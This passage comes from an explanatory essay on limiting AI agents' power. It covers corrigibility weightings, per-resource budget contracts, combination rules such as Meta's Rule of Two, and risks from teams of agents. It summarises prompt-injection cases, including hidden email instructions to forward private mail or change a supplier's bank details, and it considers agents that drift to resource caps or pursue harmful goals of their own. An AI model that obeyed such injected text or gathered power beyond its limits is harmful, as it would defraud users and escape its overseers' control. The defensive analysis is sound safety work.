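### Nayebi's five objectives

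In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) uses priorities to make an AI *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct it or shut it down. In the simplest version, the AI can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve the action or shut the AI down. It can also send the human a message. The table gives an example weight for each of the AI's five objectives.

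| Objective | Range | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | −1 or 1 | 35 |
| Keep the off-switch working | −1 to 0 | 23 |
| Tell the truth | −1 or 1 | 22 |
| Avoid side effects | −1 to 0 | 21 |
| Do the task | −B to B | 1 |

The AI maximises the weighted sum of all five. If α₁ to α₅ are the weights in order, they have to be positive, each has to be larger than the next, and they have to satisfy

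α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
α₄ > (2B/|c_min|) × α₅.

B is the largest possible size of the task reward, and c_min is the mildest nonzero side-effect penalty. With B = 1 and c_min = −0.1, the example weights satisfy all three conditions, since 35 > 33.5, 22 > 11.5 and 21 > 20.

The theorem is that every optimal policy then waits for approval, leaves the off-switch working, tells the truth, has no side effects, and does the task as well as it can within those limits. The proof compares the worst result of following each priority with the best result of breaking it:

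- Waiting scores at least 35 − 22 − 21 − 1 = −9, even if the AI lies, causes the worst side effects and fails at the task. Acting without approval scores at most −35 + 22 + 1 = −12.
- Once the AI waits, telling the truth scores at least 35 and lying scores at most 14.
- Once it waits and tells the truth, having no side effects scores at least 56, and having even the mildest ones scores at most 55.9.

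The weight on the off-switch plays no part in these comparisons, because an AI that waits has already left the switch alone.

The theorem relies heavily on the assumptions that the task reward has a known bound, that someone can determine whether each message is true, and that the AI always has a truthful message available that causes no side effects. It doesn't require the human to be sensible, but the outcome can be bad if they aren't. In Nayebi's example, an overseer approves everything, including harmful actions, and ends up worse off even though the AI behaves correctly throughout.

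The margins also matter, because a real AI has to learn its objectives from data. Nayebi proves a limit on how often a learned version breaks the rules. It depends on a combined error, ε, which is the amount by which training falls short of the best policy plus four times the largest error in the learned score. The gaps in the three comparisons are 3, 21 and 0.1, so the limit is

(1/3 + 1/21 + 1/0.1) × ε ≈ 10.4ε.

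ε would have to be below 0.001 to guarantee a failure rate below 1%, even though the total score ranges from −102 to 58. Weights of 190, 122, 121, 120 and 1 have wider gaps and would allow an ε of nearly 0.06.

Longer tasks are harder because an AI might break a rule in one round to gain more in later ones. If each round of delay multiplies a reward by γ, the proof requires each gap to be larger than the most the AI could gain in later rounds. At γ = 0.9, the proof allows for a later gain of up to 18 times the largest possible score for one round, but the gap for waiting can't exceed twice that score. For any γ of 1/2 or more, larger weights alone can't satisfy the condition, and Nayebi suggests cutting off extreme rewards. How to set the gaps automatically remains an open problem.

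### An exchange rate at the extreme

Nayebi's agent maximises one number, although he criticises methods that merge all norms into one learned number. A weighted sum can reproduce his order of priorities because the task reward has an upper limit and side effects have a smallest possible size, so a large enough weight makes even the smallest side effect outweigh the largest possible task reward. No weighted sum could reproduce the earlier ranking that used money only to break ties.

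This still trades the task off against its side effects, but at an extreme rate. With the example weights, the mildest side effect loses the AI 2.1 points, while the best and worst results on the task differ by only 2. The AI therefore scores higher by failing completely at its task than by succeeding with even the mildest side effect. That may be right for keeping an off-switch working, but it seems too strict for access to one more test server.

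Choosing the order is another judgement. If a company ranked low access above low spending, an agent would spend any amount of money to avoid needing one more permission.

Objectives can be ranked in strict priority without choosing numerical weights in advance. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) train an agent on its first objective, then on its second, using Lagrange multipliers to keep the first within a small tolerance of its best value. They note that this generally gives a different result from maximising one reward under a constraint on another. For example, an agent whose first objective was to have access to as few systems as possible would have access to none, even if its task needed two, whereas a cap of two would let it do the task.

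This method doesn't require anyone to know beforehand how much safety is achievable. But it produces a safe policy only at the end of training, so an agent practising on real systems would also need limits enforced from outside.

Priorities with thresholds are closer to caps. Tercan and Prabhu show that when an agent can meet every threshold at once, the order of the thresholds doesn't affect the best policy. An agent can always meet caps on money, compute, access and contacts together by holding none of them. A company that uses thresholds for these four resources therefore doesn't have to rank them and can use four caps instead.

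### Averages hide large losses

The side-effect objective has a separate weakness. Like Turner's penalty, it depends on how much an action changes the achievability of a set of goals, but Nayebi averages the changes over all k goals instead of adding them up. If u_i is how achievable goal i is, on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty is

(1/k) × the sum, over the k goals, of |u_i before − u_i after|,

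using the AI's best estimates. With k = 20, an action that makes one goal completely impossible changes the average by only 1/20 = 0.05. Shifting all twenty goals by 5% each has the same effect on the average.

This can defeat the priority order. With the example weights, losing one goal lowers the score by 21 × 0.05 = 1.05 points, so the AI would accept that loss for any larger gain on the task, which is worth up to 2 points. The theorem still holds, but c_min is now −0.05 at most, so the fourth weight has to be above 40. Weights of 64, 43, 42, 41 and 1 would work if the AI were always certain about its effects. But a 1% chance of losing one goal changes the average by only 0.0005, and ruling out that risk would take a weight above 4,000.

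Adding goals makes the dilution worse. Suppose one of the twenty goals is to stop an unauthorised payment, and P gains a permission that makes this impossible. If a designer adds eighty goals unrelated to payments, the penalty falls from 0.05 to 0.01, even though P has the same power.

Taking the largest change instead of the average avoids this. The penalty for the lost goal is then 1, however many other goals there are, and the penalty for the twenty shifts of 5% is 0.05. But once an AI has made one goal impossible, it can destroy the other nineteen without increasing the penalty. Adding the changes without dividing by k would count every loss in full, but would still treat twenty shifts of 5% as equal to one complete loss.

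Limiting the largest change has the same effect as setting a separate limit for each goal, just as limiting the largest share did for P and Q. But the largest change is more sensitive to errors in the estimates. If each of the twenty estimates had an independent 5% chance of falsely showing a large change, at least one would do so 64% of the time, and the AI would often reject harmless actions.

### Constrained training of language models

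Researchers already use constraints to train language models, usually to limit harmful answers rather than resources. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) describes the standard form. The model maximises its score for qualities such as helpfulness while keeping its average score on each safety measure above a threshold. Multipliers enforce these thresholds, and the theory assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin.

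Training can cycle because a higher multiplier makes the model more cautious, which lowers the multiplier, which makes the model less cautious again. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a simple problem in which one side chooses x to raise the product xy and the other chooses y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both sides take small steps at the same time, with step size a, their distance from the solution grows by a factor of √(1 + a²) at every step. With a = 0.1, they are 64% further away after 100 steps than when they started.

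Standard methods often guarantee only that the average over all steps approaches the solution. A company deploys the model from the last step, which could be breaking a constraint at that point in the cycle. Li and colleagues propose that each side predict the other's next move and correct for it. They prove that the last step then approaches the solution if the model can represent any policy. For a real neural network, it approaches a region around the solution whose size depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

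An AI can satisfy a constraint that fails to limit the right thing. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained a language model with small reward models that imitated a larger one. The larger model stood in for human judgement, so its score was the one that mattered. Some runs penalised the language model for drifting too far from its starting point. Others capped the small model's reward at a level where, according to earlier experiments, increasing the reward further might do more harm than good.

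The right penalty strength was hard to find and worked only while the language model stayed close to its starting point. The cap kept the small model's reward near the threshold, as intended, but the larger model's score continued to change. Dai and colleagues conclude that the small model's reward alone may not be enough to set a threshold. A cap of 50 contacts could fail in the same way if an agent kept to 50 but replaced junior staff with people who can approve payments.

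### Nothing to gain from staying below a cap

A weighted penalty has one clear advantage over a cap in that it applies to every unit the agent holds. With a cap alone, an agent gains nothing by holding less than the maximum. If its task needs $2,000 and the cap is $25,000, every amount in between earns the same reward. Spare money may prove useful, and the result on larger sets of options implies that it can't make the agent's best outcome worse, so training may push the agent towards the cap. The multiplier doesn't help, because it falls to zero when the agent is below the cap. Thresholded priorities have the same problem, since an agent that has met a threshold gains nothing by doing better on that objective.

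One remedy is to use low holdings only as a tie-breaker, so that among policies that stay within the caps and do the task equally well, the agent picks the one that holds the least. Designers then don't have to decide how much task performance a given amount of resources is worth, but the agent would go all the way to a cap for the slightest gain on the task.

A company could instead combine caps with a small penalty. With a $25,000 cap and a penalty of 0.01 points per $1,000 held, an agent that needs only $2,000 has a reason to hold less than the cap, because it loses 0.02 points by holding $2,000 and 0.25 by holding $25,000. It would still use the full $25,000 if the extra money raised its task reward by more than 0.23. The 0.01 weight is arbitrary, but if it is too low, the cap still limits the agent to $25,000.

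## Limiting each resource of a deployed agent separately

Training can teach an agent to stay within caps, but a company also needs something outside the agent that stops it when it goes over one. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) propose giving each running agent a contract with a separate budget for every resource it uses up. Their opening example is an engineering team that deployed four research agents in late 2025. Two of them kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and nobody noticed until a $47,000 bill arrived.

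### A contract and its budgets

A contract has seven parts.

| Part | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| Input | What the agent receives, such as a proposed change to some code |
| Output | What it must deliver, such as a list of problems, and a minimum quality |
| Skills | The tools and fields of knowledge it may use |
| Resources | A budget for each resource |
| Time | When the contract starts and how long it lasts |
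| Success criteria | Conditions for counting the job as done |
| Termination conditions | Events that end the contract whether or not the job is done |

Ye and Tan's example budgets include 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside software, 10 rounds of work and $5 in outside costs. They also list web searches and computing time. If c_i(t) is the amount of resource i that the agent has used by time t, and b_i is the budget for it, the contract requires

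c_i(t) ≤ b_i for every resource i.

The contract ends as soon as any one budget runs out, so an agent that has used its 50 calls has to stop even if it has 90,000 tokens left. For early warnings, Ye and Tan track whichever budget has the largest share used, as Ethereum's developers propose to do for blocks. Ye and Tan do use weights to judge success, counting the job as done once the total weight of the conditions met reaches a threshold. This lets good work on one condition make up for a failure on another, but an agent can't make up for overspending its dollar budget by leaving tokens unused.

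A separate program checks the agent's consumption after each action and halts the agent if necessary. The token count for a model call is available to this program only when the call ends, so one large call can still exceed the budget.

### Budgets for sub-agents

An agent could escape its limits by creating helpers with fresh budgets. Ye and Tan prevent this with a conservation rule: for each resource, all the agents together may use no more than the original budget. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) gives a version that a program can check before any agent starts. Every agent that delegates work must satisfy

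its own use + the sum of its sub-agents' budgets ≤ its own budget

for each of six resources. If this holds at every level and each agent keeps to its budget, the whole team stays within the budget of the agent at the top.

An agent with 100,000 tokens might keep 15,000 in reserve and divide the other 85,000 among its helpers equally, by the expected difficulty of their tasks, or by how much they request. Ye and Tan recommend a reserve of 10 to 15%. In their scheme, any tokens a helper doesn't use go back to a shared pool.

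Conservation suits resources that get used up. Agents can share access without using it up, so for access it makes more sense to allow a helper only permissions that its parent has.

### Four experiments

Ye and Tan tested contracts on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, two small models from 2025. In the largest experiment, one agent wrote Python programs, and another ran them against tests and asked for revisions. The agents attempted each of 70 programming problems twice. With a contract, they had 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds and at most six calls to a model, and their prompts told them how much they had used. Without a contract, they had up to six rounds and no token limit, and their prompts didn't tell them how much they had used.

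| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Variance | 5.29 billion | 10.1 million |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

Contracts reduced average token use by 90% and its variance by a factor of 525. Variance is measured in squared tokens, which makes the change look larger. The standard deviation fell from about 73,000 tokens to 3,200, a factor of 23. That is still a large improvement, and it suggests that a few runaway attempts used most of the tokens.

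The token cap itself can't have caused the savings. With 70 attempts, an average of 3,461 tokens and that variance, no attempt can have used more than about 30,000 tokens, so none reached the cap of 50,000. The savings must have come from the limits on rounds and model calls, the information in the prompts, or some combination of these. The contracts may also have reduced the number of problems the agents solved, which was 37 instead of 42, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

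The second experiment tested conservation, the rule that the budgets handed out must not add up to more than the total. On 50 topics, one agent did research, another analysed it and a third wrote a report, with 100,000 tokens between them. Ye and Tan report no violations, but one agent used 56,000 tokens from a budget of 40,000 before the program halted it. If the other two had used their full budgets, the team could have exceeded its total. The variance in report quality was 26.7 times as high without contracts as with them, but leaving out one very poor run without a contract reduces that factor to 1.4.

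In the third experiment, a model solved 50 logic puzzles under three kinds of contract. It got 70% right with no extended reasoning and 30 seconds per puzzle, 76% with a little reasoning and 60 seconds, and 86% with more reasoning and 90 seconds. It ran out of time on 26% of the puzzles under the tightest contract and 10% under the loosest.

The fourth used 24 scenarios in which an agent had to write urgent messages during a crisis. Agents with a quality threshold and a limit on rounds used 23% fewer tokens, with no significant difference in quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything.

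### Resources without a budget

These budgets cover money and compute, but not access or contacts. The list of skills controls some access, since an agent hired to analyse data can't use payment software even if it could reach it. Nothing in the contract limits whom an agent may contact. A budget large enough to cover P's money and compute would hardly restrict Q, whose influence comes from its five systems and 200 contacts.

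*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, separates budgets from permissions. A budget limits how much permitted work may run but "does not authorize that work". OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it may do there.

Limiting an agent's access can mean that far fewer attacks on it succeed. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, ran agents on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with mathematically proven security properties, and used the kernel to control which functions each agent could call. The test used *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that an agent reads. The share of attacks that succeeded was 48% when agents could call every function and 7% when they could call only the functions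 their task needed.

Every attack that still worked used permitted functions. About half of them sent money to the attacker through an agent's permission to pay a bill, which was possible because the permission didn't specify the recipient. Alhindi also took the permitted functions from the benchmark's own solutions, whereas a company would have to guess in advance which functions each task needs.

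### An agent at every cap

Suppose a company does set caps on access and contacts, using the earlier figures of 10 systems and 400 people. To keep the example simple, suppose any contact can approve a change to any system. The number of ways to get a harmful change approved is then

harm = systems × contacts,

and the company decides that no agent should exceed 500.

| | Systems | Contacts | Harm |
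|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| P with access raised to the cap | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| P with contacts raised to the cap | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| Q | 5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| An agent at both caps | 10 | 400 | 4,000 |

If the company tested P at each cap separately, without changing its other holdings, both caps would look safe. But an agent at both caps would be at eight times the harm limit, and Q, which is halfway to each cap, is already at twice the limit. A company that uses separate limits therefore has to test an agent that holds the maximum allowed amount of every resource.

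Lower caps could keep harm within 500, but they would also restrict many safe agents. The two caps would have to multiply to no more than 500, as 5 systems and 100 contacts do. If agents' holdings were spread evenly up to 10 systems and 400 contacts, about 38% of agents would be within the harm limit, but at most 12.5% would be within both caps. About two thirds of the safe agents would therefore lose resources for no benefit.

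### Forbidding combinations

A *combination rule* forbids an agent to hold certain complementary resources together, whatever the amount of each. For example, a company might bar an agent that can write to the payment system from messaging anyone who approves payments. The company can then set the separate caps higher, because the rule prevents the dangerous combination.

Where a complete ban would stop too much useful work, a rule can apply only above a threshold. The company in the example could keep its caps of 10 systems and 400 contacts but forbid any agent from having both more than one system and more than 50 contacts. The worst permitted agents would then have a harm of 400 or 500. The rule would admit P but not Q, and it would admit about 55% of the safe agents instead of a third.

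The best-known combination rule for AI agents is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Without human supervision, an agent may have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

The rule is a response to prompt injection, which nobody can yet reliably detect or block. In Meta's example, an agent manages someone's email, and a spam message tells it to forward private emails to the attacker. This attack needs all three properties, because the agent has to read the spam, see the private emails and send a message. Removing any one of them stops the attack, so the agent could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them.

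Meta modelled the rule partly on Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which tells browser developers not to combine all three of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Neither rule needs a weight or an exchange rate. If P's one system is sensitive and P reads email from strangers, P breaks Meta's rule just as Q would. Taking away four of Q's five systems would not change that.

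### Criticism of the Rule of Two

Simon Willison, a software developer whose earlier warning about a "lethal trifecta" helped inspire the rule, thinks it is the best practical advice available (*New prompt injection papers*, 2025). As evidence, he cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Attackers who adapted their methods got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

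Willison objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe", because an agent that reads untrustworthy input and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the property covering private data also covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, such as those in an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". The reply answers the objection, but companies still have the difficult job of deciding which systems matter.

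Human supervision is also a weak reason for an exception if people approve almost everything. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without thinking.

The rule protects only against outside attackers, which is a more serious limitation for a company worried about an agent's own power. Meta's examples include an internal coding agent that can change production systems with little human involvement, as long as it reads only trusted material. An agent with a harmful goal of its own wouldn't need instructions from a stranger, so the rule wouldn't stop it. The company would need other combination rules, such as one that prevents an agent from both holding the credentials for a change and contacting the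 person who approves it.

Parkinson and colleagues combine a rule of this kind with a weighted budget. Reading counts as 1, writing as 3 and administering a system as 9, and the system deducts from the budget for each minute that the agent holds a permission beyond its basic ones. If the agent has a share φ of the forbidden properties, the deduction is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ). With Meta's three properties, the multiplier is 1.5 for one and 3 for two, and the system refuses the third however much budget is left. The properties stay with the agent for the rest of the session, because it may remember private data after losing access to it.

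In a simulated example by Parkinson and colleagues, an attacker's instructions make an agent request one private code repository after another and then try to publish the contents. The budget runs out after the agent obtains eight repositories, and the combination rule blocks publication. Parkinson and colleagues accept that the absolute amounts they deduct from the budget are arbitrary. Different amounts would make the budget run out earlier or later, but the combination rule would block publication regardless.

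### Teams of small agents

Agents that each obey every limit can still be dangerous together. Suppose ten agents each have one system and 40 contacts, with no overlap. Each has a harm of 40, for a total of 400. If they cooperate, they have 10 systems and 400 contacts, and their harm is 4,000. The conservation rule prevents this when one agent creates the others, but not when ten departments each create one.

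Alhindi shows that the Rule of Two has a similar problem. A team of five agents pays a company's suppliers. One reads the suppliers' emails, one checks invoices, one coordinates, one approves payments and one makes them. Each agent obeys the rule on its own, but they pass text to one another, so instructions in an email can spread from the first agent to the other four, all of which can see private data and make changes.

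Alhindi sent the team an email with a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank details. In 40 runs, the instruction reached the coordinator 23 times, and the coordinator changed the details 7 times. Alhindi then replaced the agent that read emails with a simple program that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the instruction never reached the coordinator. This worked because the team needed only four facts from each email, whereas an agent that summarises customers' complaints would need the full text.

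Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. In the proof, a forbidden result requires two permissions that are harmless separately. If two agents each have a different one of these permissions, both pass an individual check, but together they can reach the result. A complete set of combination rules would list every *minimal unsafe set*, a dangerous combination of permissions that becomes safe if any one is removed. A team is unsafe exactly when its combined permissions include one of these sets.

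Checking whether a combination belongs on this list takes only one test of the whole combination and one test without each member, according to the definitions in Spera's paper, although the paper describes the check as computationally hard. The length of the list is a bigger obstacle. If a harm takes ten steps and either of two permissions is enough for each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal unsafe sets. Joint requirements are also common in ordinary work. Spera found them in 42.6% of recorded runs from two public collections of tasks that use several tools, although most of these were presumably harmless.

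### More settings to get wrong

A company with 30,000 agents and four caps for each has 120,000 numbers to maintain, plus its combination rules. It can reduce the number of caps it maintains by giving the same ones to every agent that does the same kind of job, but the software that enforces them can still contain mistakes.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, from 21 software projects. Khan searched for failures, so the collection doesn't show how common they are. One recurring problem arises when several sub-agents draw on the same budget at once. When Khan reproduced it in a test, the unprotected version overspent in all 30 trials. Three protected versions, including an ordinary counter that allows only one update at a time, never overspent.

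Limits can also be too strict. By default, Khan's own software reserves four to six times what a call actually costs, so it may refuse work that the agent could afford.

A small programming error can make even a correct rule fail. *Concordat* (2026), a tool for coordinating agents, subtracts a sub-agent's budget from its parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so giving a sub-agent a budget of −$1,000 would have raised the parent's budget by $1,000. It also let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out. The developers fixed both errors in the next version.

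### Caps as judgements

A company that caps each resource separately doesn't have to justify weights for comparing them, as it would with a single score. Caps of 10 systems and 400 contacts could suggest that one system is as dangerous as 40 contacts, but the company doesn't have to defend that ratio, because no agent can give up 40 contacts to get an eleventh system. The company still has to justify each cap, but it can use separate evidence for each. It could base the money cap on the largest loss it can afford, the compute cap on the smallest training run it would want to approve, and the other caps on worst-case tests.

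Mistakes also have more limited effects when each resource has its own cap. In the first table for P and Q, lowering the reference amount for money from $40,000 to $20,000 reversed their ranking. The same change to a separate cap on money would affect neither agent, because P has exactly $20,000 and Q has less.

This defence is weaker for complements, because the right cap on access then depends on the cap on contacts. Caps of 5 systems and 100 contacts keep harm within 500, and so do caps of 2 systems and 250 contacts. Moving from the first pair to the second trades three systems for 150 contacts, which is again an exchange rate. The worst case is the same for both pairs, so the company can't use evidence about harm to choose between them. It could check its records to see which pair would interfere less with its agents' work. A ban on combining the two resources would avoid the choice,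 but it would rule out any job that needs both.
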